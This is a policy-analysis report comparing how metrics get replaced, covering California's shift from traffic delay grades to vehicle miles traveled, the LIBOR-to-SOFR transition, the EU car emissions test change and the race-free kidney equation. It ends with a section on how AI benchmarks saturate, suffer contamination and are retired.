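If the 94 were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 75 and 91 percent. But the cities that replied were larger than the rest, with about 131,000 residents on average compared with 55,000, and somewhat denser. Dense cities are the most likely to have cut back on level of service, so the share among all cities may be a little higher. Barbour and colleagues report that researchers for a 2023 catalogue of local practice, *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects*, tried to establish what all 539 governments were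 doing, and that every government whose practice they could determine still used level of service somewhere.

The new metric is common in project reviews but much less so in the plans and fees behind them:

| Where localities use it | Vehicle miles traveled (VMT) | Level of service |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing individual projects | 65% have adopted a CEQA threshold | 83% require analysis outside CEQA |
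| General plan | 46% have objectives for it | 90% have goals or standards for it |
| Legal basis of the transportation impact fee, where there is one | 14% | 62% |

Another 16 percent were still working on a VMT threshold, and 7 percent informally followed another government's.

Only 15 percent had reduced their level of service analysis, by studying fewer intersections or stretches of road. Some of the others may do fairly light studies. A planner in a large city told the 2023 researchers that staff now usually look at the intersections next to a project, whereas a CEQA study might have covered 30. Four other interviewees described similar reductions.

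Moving the analysis out of CEQA matters even where the study hasn't changed, because opponents can no longer use driver delay to argue for an environmental impact report. They can still argue that a project conflicts with the general plan, but a city can amend that plan, which it could not do with CEQA.

### Do developers pay more?

Two-thirds of the 65 planners who compared costs thought that developers now pay more. Seventeen said that analyzing and mitigating both kinds of impact cost much more than level of service alone used to, and 26 said slightly more. Twelve saw no real change, and ten thought the total had fallen.

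Nearly two-thirds of respondents said that analyzing VMT cost the same as the old delay analysis or less, and one consultant interviewed for the 2023 catalogue estimated that their firm charged about 20 percent less for it. The extra cost comes from doing both. Suppose a delay study used to cost $50,000 and a VMT study costs $40,000. A developer who needs both pays $90,000, which is 80 percent more than before. Under the same state law, if the project passes a VMT screening rule and the city only wants the two nearest intersections checked, for $10,000, the developer pays 80 percent less than before.

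Planners were just as divided on mitigation costs. Of the 57 who compared the cost of mitigating VMT with the old cost of mitigating delay, 20 said mitigating VMT cost much less and 20 said it cost slightly or much more. These are planners' impressions, not developers' accounts. Planners know what fees the city charges but may not know what a developer spent on consultants. About a third of them skipped these questions.

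The savings went mostly to places that were already dense. Cities that reported much lower combined costs averaged about 10,200 residents and workers per square mile, while those that reported much higher costs averaged about 4,600. The first group was also richer, with a typical household income of about $126,000 compared with $89,000. When Barbour and colleagues considered 13 city characteristics together, income and the share of registered Democrats still predicted costs, but density did not. Their sample of 54 cities was too small to separate the effect of density from those of wealth and politics. The result should still worry the state, because higher costs in poorer cities make it harder to build inexpensive homes there.

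Planners also disagreed about whether the switch would leave more projects with significant transportation impacts; 42 percent expected fewer and 43 percent expected more. One planner described the same reversal as in the example of the two apartment buildings, saying that downtown projects now skip the VMT study and projects at the edge of town have significant impacts, whereas "Under LOS it was opposite." But only cities with both kinds of land see that reversal. In one rural county, at least 90 to 95 percent of the land was in a high-VMT zone, so almost every project faced a new requirement. A planner in a small tourist town complained that its baseline favored building outside the town center, the opposite of what legislators wanted.

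### Why cities kept the old grade

SB 743 lets cities decide whether to keep level of service in their general plans, and few have tried to remove it. Nearly four-fifths of respondents said they had not relaxed their standards since the switch, and about as many had no plans to do so.

Fees have been slow to change too. In 2019, 36 percent of the cities with a transportation impact fee said they had revised it to fit SB 743 or planned to, and another 43 percent said they might. In 2024, 32 percent of localities with a fee said they had adopted or revised it since the law passed. Most still justified the fee by the road improvements needed to maintain a level of service grade, though 83 percent spent some of the money on other modes of travel. More than half of the localities had nobody on staff developing VMT thresholds or methods, and 78 percent had turned to a consulting firm, so many would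 have to pay someone else for the nexus study that a new fee requires.

Many officials also think the grade still gives them information they need. Asked why they set level of service standards, 65 percent mentioned keeping traffic moving, 57 percent safety at intersections, and 32 percent emergency vehicles. One planner wrote that VMT studies make it easy to ignore queues and the dangers they create, and that developers dismiss such problems by pointing out that CEQA now requires only VMT. This is a fair complaint about using VMT alone. A queue that backs up from a turn lane into fast traffic is dangerous however far its drivers have traveled. It would justify a safety check at that intersection, but not a citywide minimum grade.

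Residents' dislike of traffic gives elected officials another reason to leave the standards alone. A council member who votes to accept an F grade has to defend it to the people stuck in traffic, while the benefits of less driving are spread across the whole region. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the survey did not ask residents what they wanted.

State congestion law also still requires the grade in counties that have not opted out, including San Francisco. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) publishes a congestion report every two years. *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025), from that December, gave nearly all the main downtown streets a D in the evening rush, and the freeways approaching and crossing downtown grades from D to F. SFCTA has added measures that better suit the city's transit-first policy, such as the ratio of car speed to bus speed, which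 was 1.8.

One of these additions revealed a problem that barely showed in average speeds. Evening freeway speeds fell by 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, but travel times became much less predictable. A driver with a 20-minute trip who wanted to be on time 95 percent of the time had to allow about 7 extra minutes in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The San Francisco reports thus continue the old series while adding to it, which costs the county some money but doesn't prevent anyone from creating a bus lane.

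### Two cities that changed more

San Francisco went furthest, and did most of its work before the statewide deadline. Between 2015 and 2017 it adopted a package of three measures. It replaced delay with VMT in environmental review, charged nearly all development a citywide fee for transit, walking and cycling, and required developers to choose from a list of ways to reduce driving, such as bicycle parking or transit passes. Each option earns points, and a building with more parking needs more points.

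The city had spent about a decade trying to connect a new environmental metric to a new fee. According to Barbour and colleagues, it succeeded by separating them. The city based the fee on the state's development fee law instead of CEQA, so it could set the fee according to what its whole transport network needed, without tracing each payment to a particular project's impact. In a political compromise, the supervisors set the fee at about a quarter of what the supporting study would have allowed.

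Few other cities could easily copy this. Most of San Francisco already falls below the state's recommended VMT threshold, so most projects there need no detailed study. The city also runs its own buses and can spend the fee on them directly.

San Diego is a more useful example for places that include both dense neighborhoods and suburbs. It used to keep developers' fees in separate accounts for about 50 planning areas, and the newer suburban areas built up larger reserves than the older ones served by transit. In 2020 the city created four zones. In the outermost, where people drive more than 85 percent of the regional average, developers pay $1,400 for each daily mile of driving their projects produce. The city spends the money in the other three zones, where a new crossing or bike lane should replace more car trips. At least half must go to disadvantaged neighborhoods.

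If the city's reasoning is right, the arrangement reduces driving more per dollar than a bike rack in a remote subdivision would. But people who buy homes on the outskirts also help pay for sidewalks they will rarely use, while their own streets stay just as hard to walk on.

### Does the new metric stop highways?

Highways are a harder test of whether practice changed than apartments are, because freeways are usually widened to let more people drive on them. Since 2020, Caltrans guidance has made the additional driving a project causes the focus of its highway reviews.

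In 2024 Caltrans approved Yolo 80, a project to add toll lanes to Interstate 80 through Yolo County, between Davis and Sacramento. Its own environmental review had found that the lanes would increase driving and that the planned mitigation would offset only part of the increase. Caltrans concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm, and environmental groups sued. The dispute had started inside the department, where a deputy director said in 2023 that she had lost her post after objecting that Caltrans was using repaving money to widen the freeway and avoiding a proper review.

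The new lanes would have counted as an improvement to transportation under the old metric. Under the new one, Caltrans had to estimate the extra driving, call it a significant impact and pay to offset some of it. That made the widening more expensive and easier to challenge, but Caltrans still approved it. This one case can't show how often the metric works, because any widenings that Caltrans shrank or dropped because their VMT looked too high would have attracted much less attention than Yolo 80.

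Local governments are also still widening roads to protect their level of service grades. About a third of respondents to the 2024 survey had widened stretches of road for this purpose, and a sixth had added new ones. One planner said the city required wider roads for large planned developments, knowing that they would increase VMT, and then disclosed the increase and mitigated it as far as feasible. In such a case, the developer pays both to widen roads for level of service and to mitigate the VMT that the widening adds.

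Sixty percent of respondents said that the mitigation they required for delay never conflicted with what they required for VMT. Barbour and colleagues find this reassuring, and some measures do serve both aims, such as a safe bike lane that can reduce driving and shorten a queue. But the two requirements also can't conflict if one of them rarely applies. A downtown project that skips the VMT study has no VMT mitigation, so a turn lane required to reduce delay can't conflict with it, even if the lane makes the street harder to cross.

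The method for estimating added driving is still unsettled for rural roads. Caltrans' *Methodology Assessing the Vehicle Miles Traveled (VMT) Impacts of Transportation Projects* (2026) describes research, due to finish in June 2026, on whether the department can assess rural road expansions at all.

### Are people driving less?

There is no good evidence yet that the switch has reduced driving or moved new housing closer to jobs. The 2024 survey asked planners about rules, costs and expectations, and did not measure miles driven or homes built. Its researchers recommend comparing the amount, type and location of development before and after the change. That would test the law much better than counting the cities that have adopted a threshold.

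That comparison is difficult because the deadline fell in July 2020, a few months into the pandemic. The share of San Francisco's employed residents who regularly worked from home rose from 7 percent in 2019 to 46 percent in 2021, and was still 24 percent in 2023, according to SFCTA. Midweek traffic on the city streets the agency monitors was 8 percent lower in 2025 than in 2019. The city had embraced the new metric, but by 2024 it also had about 6 percent fewer residents and 6 percent fewer jobs than in 2019. Those losses could account for most of the drop in traffic, even before counting the increase in working from home.

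A study could avoid some of these problems by comparing similar sites on either side of a screening boundary, where one developer needs a VMT study and the other doesn't. If the rule matters, more homes should go up on the exempt side than before. The effect might still be small. Several planners wrote that developers choose sites based on land prices, zoning and what buyers want, and that changing the metric had made little difference. Another expected developers to avoid parts of the city marked as high-VMT on the screening map. More than half of all respondents did not expect the location of projects with significant impacts to change, often because their whole territory was on one side of the threshold.

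### The politics since 2024

Legislators have kept adjusting how the new metric applies to housing. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 768* (2024) calls for the state housing department to study how CEQA uses VMT. In 2025, AB 130 exempted much infill housing from CEQA and set up a statewide VMT mitigation program that puts developers' payments toward affordable housing near transit.

A developer with an exempt building no longer needs a VMT study, but the city may still ask for a delay study under its general plan. Level of service could therefore become the only traffic metric that applies to some of the buildings SB 743 was meant to help.

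The California Chamber of Commerce went further with Proposition 45, a ballot measure to speed up reviews and lawsuits for many kinds of projects. The California Secretary of State's official summary, *Modifies Environmental Review for Certain Projects*, lists most housing and transportation projects among them. Agencies would have had 365 business days to finish a review and courts 270 days to resolve a lawsuit, according to *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026). Supporters spent $41 million and argued that faster building would lower costs for consumers. Opponents, including environmental groups and unions, spent $30 million.

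Voters rejected the measure in November 2026, by 55.7 to 44.3 percent with about three-quarters of the votes counted. CEQA is therefore unchanged, including its use of VMT. Few voters were probably thinking about traffic metrics. Legal Planet's *BACA makes the ballot* (2026), a post on an environmental law blog, notes that the measure would have limited the types of impacts that CEQA reviews consider, which could have mattered for VMT depending on how courts read the limits. The Center for Biological Diversity's *California Voters Reject Polluters-Backed Proposition 45* (2026) warned that freeway expansions could have avoided thorough review. But the organization campaigned against the measure, and its argument was about weaker review in general, not how agencies measure traffic.

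### Other states

No state transportation department is known to have given up level of service. Of the 41 that answered the National Academies survey, about 40 use it for traffic engineering studies and 39 for designing roads. About 34 use it to explain a project's effects to the public, which may be one reason it lasts, because people know letter grades from school. Only 26 use it in environmental impact studies, and seven use it in policies on greenhouse gases or sustainability.

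Departments unhappy with the grade have mostly revised it. Twenty of the 41 measure how bad congestion is beyond F, for instance by how long it lasts or how far the queue reaches. Minnesota divides the F for freeways into five levels, from 43 vehicles per mile of lane to more than 150. Oregon has moved further from the grade and relies mainly on the ratio of traffic to capacity, although it still reports the letter. It complained that small changes to the grade's inputs can decide whether a road meets its target.

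California, Colorado and Minnesota now give VMT a large role in deciding which roads to build, according to *Re-Examining Level of Service as a Measure of Effectiveness for Roadway Improvements* (Weiss, Buckmaster and Carbee, 2025), a review for Ohio's transportation department. Colorado wants new interchanges to come with measures that cut VMT, by 3 percent for those in metropolitan regions and 1 percent for those elsewhere. A 2023 Minnesota law aims to cut driving per person by 20 percent by 2050 and requires mitigation for major highway projects that would increase it. Minnesota officials told the Ohio reviewers that they were unsure how to hold a town to its commitments if, for example, it promised denser zoning to get its highway approved and then lost interest once the road opened.

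Virginia, by contrast, measures congestion in people instead of vehicles when it ranks projects for funding. It counts how many people get through and how many hours they lose to delay, then weighs congestion against safety, access, land use, the economy and the environment.

Ohio was looking for ways to build and maintain less pavement, a motive that does not depend on climate policy. Its guidance calls for level of service B on interstates in flat rural areas and C or D in cities. Weiss and colleagues recommended reporting total VMT, hours of travel and delay across an area whenever engineers simulate its traffic, trying cheap fixes such as signal timing before major reconstruction, and testing whether a design still works if traffic turns out higher or lower than forecast. They also suggested analyzing the two busiest hours of the day, whenever they occur, instead of the customary morning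 and evening peaks. They did not advise Ohio to drop the letter grades, and an engineer could adopt all of these changes while still grading each intersection from A to F.

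## Do other replaced metrics show the same pattern?

After California removed driver delay from its environmental law, the metric stayed in use because cities still had it in their plans and fees. Officials elsewhere have more completely replaced other metrics, even though at least as much depended on them. One was LIBOR, an interest rate written into contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Another was the laboratory test Europe used to measure carbon dioxide from cars. A third was the equation American doctors used to estimate how well a patient's kidneys worked.

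### An interest rate that banks made up

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) estimated what large banks paid to borrow without putting up collateral. Each bank on a panel submitted the rate it thought it would have to pay. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the submissions and averaged the rest. Lenders wrote terms such as "LIBOR plus 2 percent" into mortgages, business loans and bonds so the interest would follow the market.

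Contracts worth about $400 trillion once used LIBOR, according to *The end of LIBOR* (2024), a statement by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and other bodies. Most of that was the face value of derivatives, which is much larger than the payments made on them.

The banks that set the rate also held contracts whose value depended on it. On $10 billion of contracts, a change of 0.01 percentage points is worth $250,000 over three months. Barclays admitted that its staff had often adjusted submissions to benefit its own traders, mainly between 2005 and 2007 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Barclays Bank PLC Admits Misconduct Related to Submissions*). During the financial crisis, its managers also ordered lower submissions because the press had taken high ones as a sign that the bank was short of cash. Barclays paid $160 million to settle the criminal case. Regulators eventually collected almost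 $10 billion from a dozen banks and brokerages, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hayes Libor Win Puts Fraud Convictions in Scandal at Risk* (2025).

Cases against individual traders held up less well. The Associated Press' *UK Supreme Court quashes 2 bank traders' convictions* (2025) reports that trial judges had wrongly kept juries from considering whether the two men acted dishonestly. The Supreme Court's ruling was about the fairness of the trials, and Barclays's admissions still stand.

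Even honest submissions would not have saved LIBOR, because after the crisis banks mostly stopped borrowing from one another in this way and had few real loans to report. Regulators brought in a new administrator and told banks to use actual transactions where they had any, but most submissions still depended on judgment. Some banks left the panel. In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, then head of the FCA, said it had taken considerable effort to persuade the others to stay. They had agreed to continue only until the end of 2021.

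By then the United States had chosen a successor. The Federal Reserve had convened a group of private firms, the Alternative Reference Rates Committee, in November 2014, and in June 2017 the group unanimously recommended the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), the cost of borrowing cash overnight with U.S. Treasury securities as collateral. According to the committee's closing report, ARRC (2023), LIBOR's administrator had declared the old rate compliant with international standards, but the committee ignored the declaration and checked for itself whether enough lending took place.

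Most firms had treated the search for a successor to LIBOR as a precaution against something unlikely. Bailey's speech changed many minds, but most firms kept using LIBOR even after regulators warned that it would probably end. They had reason to, since a contract is easier to trade or hedge when it uses the same rate as everyone else's. California cities had a similar reason to keep the traffic metric that their neighbors used and the courts had accepted.

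### Contracts nobody could amend

Many existing contracts would run past LIBOR's end. Most had a fallback clause for when the rate was unavailable, but lawyers had written these clauses for an interruption of a few days. A typical floating-rate bond required an agent to ask banks for quotes. If none replied, the interest would freeze at the last published LIBOR for the rest of the bond's life. Some business loans would have switched to a much higher rate. Amending a bond usually took the consent of every holder, which was often impossible to get.

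New York passed a law to deal with such contracts in 2021, and several states followed. Congress covered the rest of the country in March 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulations Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2023), a contract that already named a workable replacement kept it. If a contract had no fallback, or relied only on polling banks or on old LIBOR values, a SOFR-based rate chosen by the Federal Reserve took over automatically. Some contracts let a particular person pick the new rate. That person was protected from lawsuits if they chose the Federal Reserve's rate, and that rate applied automatically if they chose nothing in time. The U.S. Code also prevents either side from treating the switch as a breach or a reason to end the contract.

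SOFR is normally lower than LIBOR because the lender holds collateral, so replacing LIBOR with SOFR alone would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. The industry therefore added a spread to SOFR. ICMA's *Adjustment spread for use in certain LIBOR bond fallbacks* (2020) describes the spread as a way to preserve the economics of the original contract. BISL's *IBOR Fallback Rate Adjustments Rule Book* (2025) sets it at the median difference between the two rates over five years. According to ISDA (2021), the trade association for derivatives, the spread became final on March 5, 2021, when the FCA announced LIBOR's end dates. Congress wrote a spread for each borrowing period into law, including 0.26161 percentage points for three months.

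For a bond, the new rate is:

New interest rate = term SOFR + spread + the contract's original margin

Mayer Brown's *Fed Adopts Final Rule Implementing the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act* (2022) explains that floating-rate notes moved to term SOFR, a version of SOFR for longer periods. Suppose an investor holds a $1 million note paying three-month LIBOR plus 2 percent, and three-month term SOFR is 5 percent. With a spread of 0.26161 percent added to term SOFR, the new rate is 5 + 0.26161 + 2 = 7.26161 percent, which pays about $18,154 a quarter. Without that spread, the note would pay $17,500 a quarter, and the investor would lose about $2,600 a year.

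The spread preserved the contract's value only on average. LIBOR tended to rise when lenders worried about banks, but the spread is fixed. In the next banking crisis, the investor will miss the extra interest that LIBOR would have paid, and the borrower will save it. The spread could also differ from the gap between the two rates on the day of the switch. For consumer loans, Congress had the amount added to the borrower's rate move evenly from that gap to the fixed spread over a year. If the gap was 0.10 points on the last day of LIBOR, the added amount was about 0.18 after six months and 0.26 after twelve.

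Congress could not rewrite contracts under foreign law. For those, the FCA used its legal power to require LIBOR's administrator to keep publishing some rates under a new formula. "Synthetic" dollar LIBOR was term SOFR plus the fixed spread, as Mondaq (2023) reported, so a contract that still named LIBOR would in effect pay the successor rate without an amendment. The FCA did not intend these rates for new contracts and gave each an end date. The yen rates stopped at the end of 2022 and the last sterling rate in March 2024. LIBOR ended on September 30, 2024, when the last three dollar rates were published for the final time.

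ARRC was judging its own work when it called the transition successful, but LIBOR did end without serious disruption, and SOFR is now the main dollar benchmark. The transition took millions of hours and billions of dollars. ARRC concluded that firms could have avoided much of that work by writing workable fallback clauses from the start, and it now advises them to name a replacement for SOFR too. British regulators still warn firms against newer rates that could bring back many of LIBOR's problems.

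### Europe's emissions test

The European Union limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells. It used to measure these emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a test designed in the 1970s in which a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (Suarez, Komnos and colleagues, 2023) estimates that by 2017, emissions in real driving were almost 40 percent higher than the official figures.

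The test's loose conditions made low results easier to get. The assumed weight of the car was lower than in normal use, and a manufacturer could apply one car's result to similar models that emitted up to 4 percent more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) acknowledges that the growing gap had eroded the benefits of its limits.

In 2017 the Union introduced the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). It covers about 23 kilometers, compared with 11 in the old test, has more changes of speed, and allows for passengers, luggage and optional equipment. The same car usually gets a higher result. Keeping the 95-gram target would therefore have made the standard much stricter without a vote.

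From 2017 to 2020, official records included results from both procedures. This is parallel running, which means reporting an old and a new metric side by side for a period before dropping the old one. Manufacturers could calculate the NEDC figure with a simulation instead of testing the car twice. For 2021 to 2024, the Union converted each manufacturer's target, before adjusting for changes in vehicle weight, like this:

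New target = old target × average WLTP emissions in 2020 ÷ average NEDC emissions in 2020

Manufacturers could gain from this formula by reporting high WLTP emissions in 2020, which would loosen their later targets. A high WLTP figure did not affect their compliance that year, because the 2020 target still used the NEDC. They could also declare higher emissions than they had measured, though not lower. The Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* called this "a huge incentive" that the European Commission had created by accident.

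A hypothetical manufacturer's cars average 100 grams on the old test and 116 on the new one. If its old target was 95 grams, an honest conversion gives a new target of 110.2 (95 × 116 ÷ 100). If it instead declares 121.6 grams in 2020, its new target becomes 115.5. The next year it can declare the same cars at 116 and miss the target by half a gram instead of nearly six.

The Commission found signs of this in 2018. In the 114 sets of test data its researchers examined, the declared WLTP values were on average 4.5 percent above the measured ones, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*. Under the old test, declared values were typically about 4 percent below measured ones. There was also some evidence that manufacturers had set up test cars to do badly on the new test and well on the old one, though manufacturers denied any trickery.

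Officials closed part of the loophole. The Commission revised the procedure for comparing the two tests in December 2018, according to the ICCT's *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values*. The 2019 regulation based the targets for 2025 onward on measured emissions, but left the 2021 to 2024 targets tied to declared ones. Suarez and colleagues found that declared values for cars registered in 2020 averaged 4.8 percent above measured ones. Declared WLTP emissions were 1.211 times the NEDC figure, and measured emissions were 1.157 times that figure. Multiplying the 95-gram target by those ratios gives about 115 and 110 grams, so manufacturers as a group had roughly 5 grams of slack for four years.

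Not all of that was gaming. A manufacturer that tests a car only once has to declare at least 1 percent more than it measured, and many leave a larger margin to reduce the risk that production cars fail a later check. Kia's margin averaged under 2 percent and Seat's over 6, which suggests that manufacturers partly chose their margins but doesn't show why.

The new test's results may diverge from real driving, as the old test's did. To catch this earlier, the EU requires new cars to carry devices that record their fuel use and national authorities to test cars already on the road, according to EU Monitor. California has no comparable routine check on whether residents of a new building drive as little as its traffic study predicted.

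### The kidney equation

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter it too slowly. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys. The standard American equation of 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine at the same level of kidney function. An adult can start to build up waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20 milliliters a minute, adjusted for body size, or when dialysis begins. The multiplier could therefore delay that start for a Black patient.

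For a man with a creatinine level S above 0.9 milligrams per deciliter, the old equation and its 2021 replacement are:

2009 estimate = 141 × (S ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if Black)

2021 estimate = 142 × (S ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

Suppose a Black man and a white man are both 50 and have a creatinine level of 3.7. The old equation gives 20.8 for the Black man and 18.0 for the white man, so only the white man qualifies. The new equation gives 19.1 for both, so both qualify.

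Some hospitals had dropped the multiplier on their own before a new equation existed. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force, and in September 2021 it recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race. Inker and colleagues published the equation that month in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, after testing it against direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated function in Black patients by a median of 3.7 milliliters a minute and in others by 0.5. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others.

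The new equation spread the error more evenly but did not remove it, and it is less accurate than the old one for patients who are not Black. Some of them may now get a diagnosis or a place on the waiting list later than they should. The simpler option, deleting the multiplier from the old equation, underestimated kidney function in Black patients by 7.1. The task force also encouraged wider use of a second blood marker, cystatin C, which improves the estimate but costs more to test.

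The two societies could only recommend the equation to laboratories, but the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network sets the rules for the national waiting list. In June 2022 its board prohibited hospitals from using race-based estimates to list patients, starting at the end of July.

That rule did not help people who had already joined the list late. In December 2022 the board told kidney transplant programs to look for Black patients who would have qualified sooner without the multiplier and to correct their waiting time, giving the programs a year from January 2023. A patient who qualified in March 2021, but whose old blood tests showed that he would have qualified in March 2019 without the multiplier, gained two years. By mid-March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had received extra time, about two years on average, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the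 list.

Kidneys are scarce, so patients whose waiting time stayed the same dropped in priority relative to those who gained time. The network accepted this because the advantage these patients lost had come from the old formula.

### The four cases side by side

| | California roads | LIBOR | Car test | Kidney equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had authority? | The state over environmental review; cities over their own plans | The British regulator over publication; Congress over contracts under U.S. law | The European Union | The transplant network over its list; nobody over every laboratory |
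| Did a successor exist first? | Not when the law passed, but before the old rule ended | Yes, for dollars from 2017 | Yes, in parallel from 2017 | Yes, from 2021 |
| What happened to old commitments? | City plans and fees stayed tied to delay | Contracts got the new rate plus a fixed spread | Targets rose by the ratio of new to old results | Patients got back lost waiting time |
| Was the old metric switched off? | Only in environmental review | Yes | Yes, for targets from 2021 | Yes, for transplant listing |
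| How long did it take? | Nearly 7 years from the law to the statewide deadline | Nearly 10 years from the U.S. committee to the last rate | Over 3 years of parallel running | About 2 years from task force to ban, then 18 months to finish corrections |

These four cases can't prove a rule. They are well documented partly because the replacement went ahead, and a fair test would include metrics that reformers tried and failed to replace. The durations also depend on the starting point. Barclays employees told regulators in late 2007 that banks' dollar submissions were too low, almost 17 years before the last LIBOR rate was published. California took about as long to replace level of service after San Francisco's 2003 study of it.

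In all four cases, people who worked with the metric pointed out its faults well before anyone with enough authority acted. The responsible authority also kept the old metric until it had a replacement. California passed its law before the new guidelines were ready, but it kept driver delay in force until they were.

The cases differ most in what happened to old commitments. The financial industry, the European Union and the transplant network each carried them over or corrected them, and could then stop using the old metric for that purpose. California left cities to revise their own plans and fees, and most kept level of service. The lack of a conversion doesn't fully explain this, because many planners also wanted to keep measuring delay. Conversion would also have been much harder in California, which was changing what it wanted from its roads as well as how it measured them. LIBOR and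 SOFR are both borrowing costs, the two car tests both measure carbon dioxide, and both kidney equations estimate kidney function. Adding 0.26 percentage points to SOFR gives a tolerable substitute for LIBOR, but no formula turns seconds of delay into miles of driving.

Who produces the number also matters. Only one company published LIBOR, so when it stopped publishing the rate, nobody had a current figure to use. But any engineer with traffic counts can calculate a level of service grade, and any laboratory can still run the 2009 kidney equation. Officials can only end particular uses of metrics like these, one rule at a time.

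Converting old commitments creates new opportunities to cheat. Manufacturers knew by 2017 that their 2020 figures would set their later targets, and had time to adjust those figures. The LIBOR spread was harder to influence because it used a median of five years of rates, and more than half of that period had passed before the industry settled on the formula in 2019.

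## How are AI benchmarks retired, and what keeps old ones in use?

AI developers replace benchmarks far more often than governments replace traffic grades or emissions tests, mainly because models improve until they answer nearly every question correctly. Usually nobody has the authority to retire a benchmark. Researchers publish a harder test, and developers start reporting scores on it in their announcements instead of the old one, which other people often keep using.

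GLUE, a set of nine tests of how well a program understands English, came out in 2018. Within about a year, the best models outscored the people tested for comparison. Many of the same researchers released SuperGLUE in 2019, with eight tasks chosen to be harder, and models passed its human score in early 2021. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2026), a public leaderboard still tracks results on MNIST, a 1998 benchmark of handwritten digits, even though models now read about 99.87 percent of the digits correctly.

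### How benchmarks wear out

Developers want a score to show how a model would do on similar questions it has never seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that justify this: the test questions are independent of the model, they are a random sample of the kind of question that matters, and there are enough of them. If a model's true success rate is p and the test has n questions, chance alone can move the score by about:

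Margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model that gets 80 percent of 500 questions right, the margin is 3.5 percentage points either way.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *SvelteBench Visualization* shows 31 of 246 models tied at 100 percent on a small test of writing code for the Svelte web framework. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks 71st with 93.3 percent, behind several older Claude models, probably because of a few failed attempts rather than a loss of ability.

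Saturation can also hide large differences. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, published the scores below in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). They are for an old and a new version of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well AI agents work through a computer's command line.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
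| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| SWE-1.7 (Cognition) | 81.5% | 7.6% |

Cognition ran the old and new versions of the benchmark in parallel, which somewhat hurt the reputation of its own model, SWE-2. SWE-2 leads on the old version but scores less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra on the new one.

Leaked answers break the first of the three conditions. Models learn from text on the internet, which often includes a benchmark's questions and solutions. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a study of two older programming tests. Riddell, Ni and Cohan compared the questions most similar to models' training data with the least similar ones and found performance gaps of 32 to 62.5 percent. Some of the gap may be because common kinds of question are also easier.

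Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing the answers. They may run benchmarks regularly while they build a model, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) points out, and keep whichever version scores best. Suppose a developer tests ten versions, each with a true success rate of 80 percent, on the same 500 questions. If chance affects each version's score independently, the highest score will on average be nearly 3 percentage points above the true rate. The top-scoring version would lose that advantage on a new set of questions.

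### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, partly because earlier tests had become too easy for models. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

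Tools, such as web search, account for some of that rise. In a table from R&D World (2026), GPT-5.5 scores 41.4 percent without tools and 52.2 percent with them, and Claude Mythos 5 scores 59.0 percent without and 64.5 percent with them. A chart that mixes the two kinds of score can therefore overstate a year's progress by 5 to 11 points, though a 66-point rise is far too large for tools alone to explain.

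The exam's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in its main index, and the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original exam as a "legacy" test. In the company's October 2026 results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond, leaving room for improvement on only about a third of the questions.

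In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), Google DeepMind tried to get more information out of easy questions. The benchmark has 544 prompts in groups of four, including one that asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but only 80.5 to 92.4 percent when they had to succeed consistently across a group. Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time gets four answers in a row right only 88.5 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The stricter rule separates models that a plain average would leave almost tied. Google DeepMind also published only about a fifth of the prompts, which makes leaks less likely.

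### OpenAI and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each problem combines a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a change without seeing the tests it must pass. Some of those tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon reported scores on it with almost every major model release.

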